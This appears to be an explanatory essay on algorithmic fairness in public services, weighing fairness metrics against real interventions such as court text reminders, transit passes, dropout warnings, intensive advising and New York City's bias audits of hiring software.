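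Giving help to the people who would benefit most doesn't remove conflicts over fairness. *Learning to be Fair* (2021) considers a public defender's office that gives some clients rides to court. The policy that leads to the most court appearances may give one group a larger share of the rides than another. The paper shows the range of policies between that one and an equal share for each group, so that people can decide how many appearances they would give up for a more equal distribution.

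A policy can also favour one group by one measure of benefit and a different group by another, as *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows. Suppose ordinary support raises one group's chance of stable housing from 20% to 50%, and intensive support would raise it to 80%. Another group's chance rises from 50% to 60% with either kind. If everyone gets ordinary support, the second group could argue that the policy favours the first, which gains 30 points while the second gains 10. But the first group could argue that the policy favours the second, which gets its best available result while the first falls 30 points short of its own.

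### More places or a better score?

An agency with a limited budget may have to choose between improving its predictions and helping more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares these options with a *prediction-access ratio*:

Prediction-access ratio = gain from a small increase in access / gain from a small improvement in prediction

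The agency should expand access if the ratio is greater than the cost of the expansion divided by the cost of the improvement in prediction. In a simple model where benefits follow a normal distribution, the ratio is about γ / α, where α is the share of people the agency can help and γ is the square root of the share of the variation in benefit that its predictions explain.

Suppose a tutoring programme has places for 5% of pupils, and its predictions explain only 4% of the variation in how much pupils would benefit. Then γ is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4. More places are the better investment unless they cost over four times as much as a comparable improvement in the predictions. This is because most pupils would gain something from tutoring, so tutoring two of them usually does more good than working out which one would gain slightly more and tutoring only that one.

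Perdomo limits this result to interventions that benefit most people, costs that the agency knows, and models that describe the situation correctly. The result therefore doesn't support expanding detention. When an intervention can do harm, accurate predictions also protect people who shouldn't receive it.

In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) apply the same idea to agencies that want to find the people in greatest need. They conclude that prediction is "a first and last-mile effort", most valuable when an agency can predict almost nothing, or when its predictions are nearly perfect and it has just enough places for those in need. In between, where most real systems operate, a small increase in capacity usually helps more than an equal-sized increase in the share of variation explained. If expanding capacity costs much more than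 improving prediction, prediction is the better investment over a wider range.

They tested this on records of 553,980 periods of unemployment in Germany. Their model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the periods lasted over a year, which Germany defines as long-term unemployment.

| Share of jobseekers the agency screens | Long-term unemployed it finds with the model | Long-term unemployed it would find at random |
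|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 25% |
| About 40% | 75% | About 40% |

The model is useful, since screening a quarter of jobseekers with it finds more than twice as many people in the target group as screening at random. But an agency with places for only 15% of jobseekers would need about 25 percentage points more capacity to reach three-quarters of that group. Using a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper lowered the share found by only 1% to 8%. An agency could use the simpler model and spend the savings on more places.

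Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues provide good evidence about finding people who need help, but they don't measure whether helping them led to work sooner. They also assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm.

Greater access can also settle a dispute over fairness. With a fixed number of places, the agency can give one group more places only by taking them from another. If it screened everybody, it would reach 100% of the long-term unemployed in every group, whatever the base rates.

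### When being flagged brings help

As Castro's example of free counselling showed, the effect of a flag determines which errors people have reason to complain about. If a flag in the invented court led to useful help instead of jail, people who needed that help would be equally likely to get it in both groups, and the 23-point gap in false positive rates would harm almost no one.

*Aequitas* (2018), a toolkit for auditing models, similarly distinguishes assistive interventions, such as help with housing, from punitive ones, such as inspections that lead to fines. Whether a programme is assistive or punitive depends on what it does in practice. Supervised release, for example, can mean counselling in one place and an electronic tag in another.

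In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) worked through this choice with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office. The office had set up a unit to help people repeatedly charged with minor offences. Staff wanted to prepare individual plans, such as social services in place of an ordinary sentence, before these people returned on new charges, but they could prepare only about 150 at a time.

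The researchers trained a model on case records and used it to rank 415,614 people who had been through the system more than once. Over the next six months, 4.4% of them had a new case or jail booking. Of the 150 people the model ranked highest, 109 (73%) did. In a later test on data the researchers had not yet seen, the figure was 69%.

The unit would use a plan only if the person returned, so a false positive wasted staff time but did little harm to anyone else. The people who could lose out were those who returned without a plan, so the researchers compared each group's true positive rate, which they call recall. Recall was tiny in every group, because over 18,000 people returned and there were only 150 plans. It was also unequal across groups. Hispanic people in particular made up a smaller share of those with plans than of those who returned.

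The researchers offered the office several ways to respond. It could equalise the rates without adding any plans by setting a separate threshold for each group. The share of plans going to people who returned would then fall from 72.7% to 70.7%, or about three fewer people out of 150. Alternatively, it could keep the original 150 people and add others until every group reached about the same rate as the best-served one. Nobody would lose a place, but the office would need 218 plans, nearly half as many again.

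They also suggested giving higher true positive rates to groups that returned more often. Equal rates would help each group in proportion to its needs, if the plans worked equally well for everyone, but would leave the existing disparities in place. Higher rates for the groups that returned more often might narrow those disparities over time. The office had to choose between these aims, which it could not do by calculation.

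In this project, the office had decided to offer help before the researchers measured any gap, so the metric did not prompt the intervention, but it did affect who would receive help. The choice of metric also depended on who would use the list. If the police used it to decide whom to watch, false positives would cause serious harm.

Rodolfa and colleagues assumed that the plans would benefit people, and said the city should test this regularly. If the plans harmed people, equal true positive rates would only spread that harm evenly among the people who returned.

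## Do interventions beyond prediction work when they are tried?

Some of these interventions work. Text messages about court dates, one of the options that Mitchell and colleagues list, have the best evidence and usually reduce missed dates modestly. The evidence for free transport and dropout warnings is weaker. A programme of intensive advising raised graduation rates at only one of the 11 universities that tried it.

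### Reminding defendants about court

When a defendant in the United States misses a mandatory court date, the judge often issues a bench warrant, which orders the police to arrest the defendant the next time they encounter them. In many places, these arrests account for 14% to 30% of jail bookings, according to *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025).

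Researchers tested text message reminders of court dates with the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, in 2022 and 2023. They randomly assigned 5,709 clients with mobile numbers on file either to receive the texts or not. The texts arrived seven days, three days and one day before each court date, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

| Outcome | Without texts | With texts | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
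|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.5 points (0.9 to 4.1) |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% | 3.1 points (1.1 to 5.1) |
| Jail because of a missed court date | 6.6% | 5.2% | 1.4 points (0.2 to 2.6) |

Warrants at the first court date and jailings both fell by about a fifth, with similar results for felonies and misdemeanours. The text messages cost about 60 cents per client per case. For every 1,000 clients, 14 fewer went to jail, so the office spent about $43 on texts for each person it kept out of jail. Across the confidence interval, that cost ranges from $23 to $300.

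The figures for the whole trial may understate the benefit. When the first phase ended, the office began texting everyone in it, including the comparison group, according to the 2023 preprint by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues. But the office couldn't text everybody, because it had a mobile number for only about two-thirds of the clients who had suitable court dates during the trial. The researchers also expect reminders to have little effect on the total number of people in jail, because people jailed for missing court usually have short stays.

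Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence, such as disorderly conduct. Among more than 20,000 people who had given the police a phone number, 37.9% of those who received no texts missed court, compared with 29.9% of those who did. Texts that mentioned the possibility of arrest reduced missed court dates by 9 to 10 percentage points, while texts that only encouraged people to plan their visit reduced them by 6.

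The researchers also worked with the city to redesign the summons. The new form moved the court date from near the bottom to near the top, and the warning about arrest warrants from the back to the front. They compared the last people to get the old form from a particular police officer with the first people to get the new one from the same officer, without randomising the forms. Missed dates fell from 47% to 40.8%. By September 2019, the new form had prevented about 23,000 warrants, compared with 7,800 for the texts, because everyone with a summons gets a form, whereas only 11% of people had given a phone number.

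Chohlas-Wood and colleagues compare their results with five earlier randomised trials of automated texts: the New York trial and those by Chivers and Barnes, Owens and Sloan, Lowenkamp and others, and Emanuel and Ho. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the texts had no effect.

| Trial | Defendants | Missed court or got a warrant without texts | Change with texts | P-value |
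|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chivers and Barnes | 946 | 22.5% | +1.8 points | 0.51 |
| Owens and Sloan | 1,096 | 50% | −6 points | 0.08 |
| Lowenkamp and others | 10,228 | 13% | −2 points | 0.07 |
| Fishbane and colleagues | Over 20,000 | 37.9% | −8 points | Below 0.001 |
| Emanuel and Ho | 30,870 | 21% | −8.2 points | Below 0.01 |

Four of the five studies found effects in the same direction as Santa Clara's, and the exception is the smallest study. If half of its 946 defendants received texts, its margin of error was about 5 percentage points either way, so its result is compatible with a reduction as large as Santa Clara's. The evidence that texts keep people out of jail is weaker. Emanuel and Ho also looked at jail bookings and found no statistically significant effect, and the confidence interval for jail in Santa Clara nearly reaches zero.

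### Free transport in Seattle

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest paying for defendants' transport to court. *Can transportation subsidies reduce failures to appear in criminal court?* (Brough, Freedman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of this idea, at Seattle's municipal court. The researchers randomised days instead of people, so eligible defendants received a public transport card if they left jail on some days but not on others. They had planned to enrol 4,000 people, but Covid-19 ended the trial after about eight months, when only 468 had enrolled.

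The first cards carried $15 of credit. Half the recipients used it up within 22 days, but the first hearing was 27 days away on average. The researchers therefore switched to passes that gave two to three months of free travel.

Of the people who received either kind of card, 47% missed their first pretrial hearing, compared with 42% of those who received nothing. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the gap to 3.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6-point reduction in missed hearings to a 13-point increase. For the longer passes alone, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval extended about 15 points in either direction.

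In one of the 12 comparisons, people who received a card were 10 percentage points more likely to miss a hearing and get a warrant at some point in their case, a statistically significant difference. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be due to chance, and it is hard to see why a bus pass would keep someone away from court.

J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, says in its summary *Can Transportation Subsidies Reduce Failures to Appear in Criminal Court?* that the results rule out any large effect. That is reasonable for the cards as a whole but too strong for the longer passes, where the results don't rule out a 15-point reduction, nearly twice the effect of New York's texts.

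The trial is more informative about cost. Brough and colleagues estimate that each card cost about $50. Even at the most optimistic end of the confidence interval, the programme would have spent at least $900 to prevent one missed hearing, or $500 with the longer passes. They compare this with a court cost of $454 per missed date, taken from the New York study by Fishbane and colleagues. But Fishbane and colleagues give $454 as the cost of an arrest, and only $21 as the staff cost of a warrant. Free transport is therefore an even worse way for a court to save money than the comparison suggests.

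However, the court gave passes to all eligible defendants, whether or not they had trouble getting to court, and more than a third of people with the longer passes didn't use them in the first 60 days. The trial can't show whether free rides help people who live far away and have no car. The passes also had other benefits, since recipients averaged nearly one trip a day in the first month.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

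The texts and transport cards did not depend on a risk score, but staff in many American schools use predictions to decide which pupils need attention. Wisconsin's education department launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system estimates each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time, for pupils in grades 5 to 8, and labels them low, moderate or high risk.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked these predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and under 70% of high-risk pupils.

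To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared pupils with scores just above and just below each cut-off. These pupils were almost equally likely to graduate but had different labels, so any difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would probably be caused by the label. They estimated that labelling a pupil high risk instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Labelling a pupil moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

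The high-risk label may therefore have helped a lot or not at all. The state recommended that schools attend to high-risk pupils first, but didn't require it, and schools chose their own forms of help, such as tutoring or counselling. The estimates also apply only to pupils near the cut-offs. Perdomo and colleagues cite two randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere, whose results were not much more encouraging. In the larger trial, with 73 schools, the system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

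#### Helping whole schools

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have chosen whom to help without scoring individuals. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on information about schools and districts, such as school size and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% ranked most at risk by each model, 61% graduated on time for the first model and 68% for the second. The individual data therefore helped only a little in finding future dropouts.

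Whether the difference matters depends on how the help works. The table assumes that the state helps 11% of 40,000 pupils, or 4,400.

| Assumed effect of the help | Extra graduates with individual scores | Extra graduates with school and district data |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 points to each pupil's chance of graduating | 220 | 220 |
| Prevents one in ten dropouts | 172 | 141 |

Perdomo and colleagues assume something like the first row, where the two methods do equally well. In the second row, the gain in graduates is about 22% larger with individual scores, because they find more of the pupils who would otherwise drop out. The school-based method can also miss struggling pupils in successful schools. But it requires less personal data, and it suits improvements that a school can't make for one pupil at a time, such as smaller classes.

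Five of Wisconsin's 500 or so high schools have graduation rates close to 70%, and together they account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Raising their rates to the state average of 90% would reduce the number of dropouts statewide by about 7%. The researchers did not test a way to do this. They think the main obstacle is finding help that works, not finding the pupils who need it.

### Advising at Georgia State University

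*MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) evaluated a programme that combined predictions with much more generous help. In 2016, eleven American universities randomly assigned nearly 11,000 students to intensive or ordinary advising. All the students were from low-income families or the first in their family to attend college. Most of the programme's advisers had 150 students or fewer, a much lighter load than usual. The advisers helped students plan their degrees and contacted them when an alert suggested a problem.

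After six years, the programme had no significant effect on graduation or continued enrolment across the 11 universities. At Georgia State, however, students in the programme had a graduation rate 7 percentage points higher than those with ordinary advising. Georgia State continued the programme for all six years, while the other universities stopped after three. Georgia State had also developed the programme, according to Arnold Ventures' *Long-Term Follow-Up of a Randomized Controlled Trial*.

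The gain could also be due to chance. If the programme had no effect anywhere, there would still be about a 24% chance that at least one of 11 universities would show a statistically significant gain. That should make us cautious, but less so than if the gain had appeared at a university nobody had reason to single out in advance. Results from another university that ran the full programme for six years would help.

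The trial tested the whole program, so it can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the extra attention. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined the advisers' contribution using records of 5,269 meetings at Georgia State. Five kinds of action, which made up about two-thirds of everything the advisers did, were related to students' later results even after accounting for the data available to an algorithm. The advisers' notes also mentioned money troubles and personal circumstances that would not be in an algorithm's data.

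Schechtman and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns don't prove that the advisers made good choices. An adviser might, for example, recommend career counselling mainly to students who would have done well anyway. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a university could reproduce Georgia State's gain by buying the software without hiring the advisers.

### New Jersey's bail reform

New Jersey's reform was much larger than any of these programmes. In 2017, the state introduced a risk assessment for defendants and nearly stopped using money bail. Pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues, who cite an earlier paper. They also warn that risk tools are often introduced alongside other reforms, such as changes in prosecution, which makes a tool's effect hard to isolate.

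Some of the 67% decline might have happened without the reform, for example if the police were making fewer arrests. Even a good estimate of the reform's effect would not show what would happen in another state that adopted the risk assessment but kept money bail.

Reforms like this can also be hard to sustain. Stotler (2025) reports in *A Simple Reminder Can Prevent Missed Court Dates* that President Trump signed an executive order in August 2025 threatening to cut federal funding to places that have eliminated cash bail.

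### Did the gaps between groups shrink?

The main results from Santa Clara and Seattle do not include separate estimates by race. In Seattle, such estimates would have been too uncertain to be useful.

In New York, Fishbane and colleagues had no reliable data on defendants' race or wealth, so they compared neighbourhoods. Text messages reduced missed court dates by 12.5 percentage points in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods and by an average of 6.4 points elsewhere. This suggests that texts narrowed the gap between rich and poor, at least among people who had given the police a phone number, but the analysis was exploratory.

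The researchers found no sign that the effects depended on a neighbourhood's racial make-up. People in the neighbourhoods with the most Black and Hispanic residents missed 53% of their court dates, compared with 34% in those with the fewest. If the new form reduced both rates by 6 points, the gap would still be 19 points. But the form would prevent more warrants in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods, because their residents receive more summonses.

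Texts might widen the racial gap, because people in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were less likely to have given a phone number. Suppose texts reduce missed dates by 8 percentage points for everyone who gets them, but reach only 8% of people in a neighbourhood with a higher rate of missed dates and 14% in one with a lower rate. The two rates would then fall by 0.6 and 1.1 points, widening the gap by about 0.5 points.

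In Wisconsin, the estimated effect of the labels was similar for non-white pupils and too uncertain to show whether any gap had narrowed. But Perdomo and colleagues found that, among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-white pupils had scores closer to 0.6. A lower score means higher risk, so a school that followed the ranking would help white pupils before non-white pupils who needed help just as much.

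Less alarming scores harmed non-white pupils if the label led to useful tutoring, because they missed out on it, but protected them if the label brought only stigma. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), Christopher Lyons, a Black graduate of a Wisconsin high school, said the system made students of colour feel "like they automatically have less".

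The strongest evidence that an intervention helped a disadvantaged group more than others comes from Georgia State. Black students in the programme had a graduation rate 15 points higher than Black students with ordinary advising. The average gain across all students was 7 points, so other students gained less than that. Whether this closed a gap depends on which group would have had the higher graduation rate without the programme. Neither the programme nor Georgia State's alert model used race, but Black students received more advising than others, which Rossman and colleagues suggest may partly explain their larger gain. They found the difference in a follow-up analysis, so it needs confirmation.

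Across all 11 universities, first-generation students in the programme were 2 percentage points less likely to stay enrolled than those with ordinary advising, so the programme may have widened a gap. This analysis was also exploratory.

We can't tell from the fall in detention in New Jersey what happened to racial disparities. If a jail held 1,000 Black people and 500 white people before trial, and both numbers fell by 67%, it would still hold twice as many Black people as white people, but the difference would shrink from 500 to 165.

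### Did a fairness metric prompt the intervention?

The researchers don't report that a fairness metric prompted any of these interventions. The trials of texts and transport cards started from ideas about why people miss court, such as forgetting the date or having no way to get there. Georgia State created its programme in response to the obstacles that low-income and first-generation students face. A metric may have influenced an agency's internal discussions without appearing in the published research, but there is no evidence that it did.

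Wisconsin comes closest to a case where a fairness metric motivated an intervention beyond prediction. The state introduced its warning system partly because of differences in graduation rates, which were still large in 2019–20, at over 94% for white pupils and 75% for Black pupils. But these are base rates, not fairness metrics. When Perdomo and colleagues later compared the scores of white and non-white pupils, they recommended correcting the scores, which would only improve the prediction. They based their case for helping whole schools on a different comparison, between a model with individual data and one without.

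An experiment in the New York study suggests that beliefs about causes can affect which solutions people support. Fishbane and colleagues gave 304 people online the same information about how often defendants miss court, and asked what the city should do. They first asked some participants to write down one reason why someone might miss court by accident. In that group, 82% preferred reminders or clearer forms to harsher penalties, versus 63% in the comparison group.

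## Do fairness metrics distract from reform?

Mitchell and colleagues hope that trade-offs between metrics will lead people to look beyond prediction. But some critics think that while researchers and officials argue about which error rates to equalise, nobody examines the institution that uses the tool.

### Studying a score without its institution

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst and colleagues call one version of this problem the *framing trap*. Researchers fall into it when they study the algorithm without the people and organisations that turn its output into a decision. Narayanan thinks statisticians and computer scientists are attracted to fairness partly because this narrow view gives them a clean technical problem. Green similarly objects to analyses that consider only release or detention.

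Researchers can miss effects like those of Kentucky's pretrial risk assessment. After the state introduced it, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson that Narayanan quotes. Judges in mostly white rural counties eased their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed urban ones. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both groups.

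Suppose judges in two counties released half of each group before they had the tool. These invented figures show releases afterwards:

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 560 of 800 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Urban county | 110 of 200 (55%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| Both counties | 670 of 1,000 (67%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |

The two groups' overall release rates now differ by 9 percentage points, although each county's judges release both groups at the same rate. An auditor who checked only the score's error rates would miss this gap, but one who compared release rates across both counties would find it, and that comparison is also a fairness metric. The framing trap is therefore a stronger reason to measure the decisions people make with a tool than to stop measuring.

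### Narayanan's case against the field

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation, the people it judges and the society around them. Calling an algorithm fair or unfair would then be a category error, which is the mistake of giving something a property that things of its kind can't have, such as a colour to a number. He also argues that an algorithm's statistics are at best loosely connected to what happens to the people being judged.

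Narayanan wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* with Barocas and Moritz Hardt, and calls the experience a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He now thinks the algorithmic fairness movement has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He finds few cases where a discriminatory algorithm was the main problem and someone fixed it.

In other cases, the disparity was a symptom of a failing institution, or people disagreed about how much an organisation owed, as they did over Amazon's delivery areas. Sometimes the main problem was that people couldn't challenge a decision. Narayanan's example is a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, which led to a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. He says campaigners have found it much harder to win a right to appeal and similar protections than to get statistical disparities fixed.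 Appeals require staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff.

Metrics could plausibly distract from reform in this way, since an organisation can make the cheap correction and avoid the expensive one. But Narayanan bases his verdict on examples, without counting the harms that occurred or estimating how many there would have been without the movement. If a developer noticed a disparity and dropped a tool before anyone used it, there might be no public record of the harm avoided.

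### What people are owed regardless of others

Most fairness metrics compare groups with each other, so the gap would be zero whether a court's false positive rate was 5% in every group or 60% in every group. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People might still object to how the state treats all defendants. Green, for example, objects to jailing anyone for a crime they haven't committed. People might also object to a score that defendants can't understand or challenge.

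He also discusses a 2022 study by Stevenson and Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short time in jail does grave harm, so detention is justified only for people with an extremely high risk of committing a serious crime. According to the study, no existing risk assessment can identify such people. If that is right, a court that detains people based on a risk score wrongs them even if the score's error rates are equal across groups. Narayanan accepts that other methods or assumptions might give different results.

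The problem is less serious when an auditor publishes each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them. A false positive rate of 60% in every group would alarm many people, but a report that gave only the difference between groups, or only a "pass", would not show it.

### Hiring software in New York

Hiring is a good test of these criticisms because vendors already advertise that their products have passed bias audits. Narayanan doubts that many of the products work. He knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether its scores predict job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a video interview tool, the candidate scored much higher with a bookshelf in the background or while wearing glasses.

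A hiring tool that scored candidates at random would give every group the same chance, so it would tend to pass an audit of selection rates. Candidates would still have to perform for a machine whose scores had nothing to do with them. Narayanan adds that employers mostly use such tools for lower-paid jobs, such as retail and call-centre work. An auditor who examines one tool at a time can't see that poorer people bear most of this burden.

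#### What the law measures

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

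The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is a form of demographic parity:

Impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The city's rules illustrate the calculation with 2,571 applicants. These are some of the groups:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 215 of 412 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 75 of 164 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
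| Black men | 95 of 226 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 7 of 17 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Auditors must examine race and sex in combination as well as separately, which addresses the problem Crenshaw identified. In this example, women as a whole have a ratio of 0.98 and no racial group has a ratio below 0.84, but some combined groups have lower ratios.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as generally being evidence of adverse impact, but this four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and New York didn't adopt it. The only ratio below 0.8 in the city's example is for a group of 17 people, and selecting one more of them would raise it to 0.90. An auditor could also leave that ratio out, because the rules allow them to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data.

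For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Employers may use a very different cut-off. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, made up of 150 men and 50 women, it selects women at a third of the rate of men.

The required calculations don't cover age or disability. They also don't use data on how well people would have done the job, so they can't test separation, sufficiency or validity.

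#### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

Many of the ratios were unreliable because some applicants in 83% of the audits hadn't given their race or sex. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much a group's ratio could change if everyone with missing information belonged to it. In the city's example, which has 250 such people, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51, if the employer selected none of them, to 1.27, if it selected them all. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could check might have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is unlikely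 to hold, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that people with missing information resembled the other applicants.

Readers also often couldn't tell whose applicants an audit described. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own candidates. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. In at least one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results provide no information about how the tool treats real people.

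Companies nevertheless made broad claims about audit results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even when it lacked demographic data for most of the people the tools assessed. Gerchick and colleagues found no audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. This supports Narayanan's suspicion that companies can use bias audits for publicity.

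#### Who complied

Soon after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black could find results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). In a larger search, 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13 (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*).

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders can't check. If an audit is missing, the employer might have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*.

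Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios, since one below 0.8 might help someone suing them for discrimination. Such a lawsuit could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year. Some employers responded by avoiding the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether this helped candidates depends on how those employers chose people instead.

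In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its enforcement may now be changing. In a November client alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

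The law's record is good evidence that a mandatory metric can produce little useful information. It is weaker evidence about metrics in general, because the city barely enforced the law and gave employers wide discretion over whether it applied. The record also can't show whether the city would have adopted a stronger reform if it hadn't required audits. Industry lobbying helped narrow the law's definition of a hiring tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, and companies that resisted an audit requirement would probably have resisted stricter rules too.

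### Fairness theatre at an Ontario college

Even an organisation that wants to reduce a disparity may be able to change very little. Colleges often buy software to identify students at risk of not finishing their programmes, and the contract may prevent them from inspecting or retraining the model. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what a college in this position can do by adjusting the model's outputs.

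The researchers used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. Because they couldn't experiment on the college's own system, they trained a similar model on half the records and treated it as if a vendor controlled it. They used a quarter of the records to set up six published adjustment methods, and tested the results on the remaining 42,138 records.

McConvey and colleagues judged each method by which students it would put on an adviser's list. A method could flag a student who would finish, taking up an adviser's time, or miss a student who would not finish and who would then get no help. The table shows both errors for women and men before any adjustment and under two of the methods.

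| | Women missed | Men missed | Women flagged needlessly | Men flagged needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 56.1% | 40.6% | 3.4% | 6.9% |
| Reversing selected predictions | 83.7% | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Flagging about half of each group | 12.1% | 11.8% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

The first method was meant to give women and men who would finish the same chance of a correct prediction, and it nearly did, cutting the gap in their rates of needless flags from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3. The gap between the rates at which it missed women and men who needed help also narrowed, from 15.5 points to 10.3. Although both gaps used to measure separation shrank, the college would have missed far more students of both sexes who needed help, which illustrates Narayanan's complaint about comparisons.

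McConvey and colleagues use the term *fairness theatre* for cases where the metrics on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse. They think this can happen without an intention to deceive. A college may have no access to the parts of the system where the disparity begins.

They also criticize flagging half of each group, because a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to give each adviser about 100 students in the first weeks of term. That objection is about capacity. The method missed only about 12% of the students who would not finish, so a college that could afford many more advisers might reasonably prefer it.

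Two other methods adjusted predictions in the wrong direction because they treated the smallest group as disadvantaged and gave it more predictions of success. That group was international students, and the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students it missed rose from 56% to 77%.

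The remaining methods changed little or had mixed effects. Overall, the adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing disparities.

These results may not generalise far. The researchers studied only one college and couldn't compare their model's predictions with those of the college's own system. They also wrote their own versions of the six methods, which included a rule that the smallest group is disadvantaged. When they changed that rule, one of the two methods narrowed the gap it had previously widened. They had no usable data on race and couldn't measure whether advising helped anyone.

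### Metrics as diagnostics

The Ontario study also shows how metrics can be useful. McConvey and colleagues calculated each group's error rates and discovered that an apparent improvement was harmful. Their results are evidence against treating a metric as a target, but not against using it to look for problems.

In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider error rates meaningful but treat all fairness metrics as "at best diagnostics" that might alert people to discrimination in the wider system. They say nobody should treat the metrics as constraints to satisfy. If a college finds that its software misses 56% of the women who won't finish and 41% of the men, it can investigate why. It might find that some students leave for financial reasons that the model can't detect, or that the software counts a transfer to another college as a failure. It could then offer financial help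 or change how it defines failure.

A diagnostic is useful only if someone acts on it. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to reach any particular impact ratio, which is close to what the textbook recommends. But it doesn't require them to investigate a low ratio either, and the department doesn't keep a public collection of audits where others could look for patterns.

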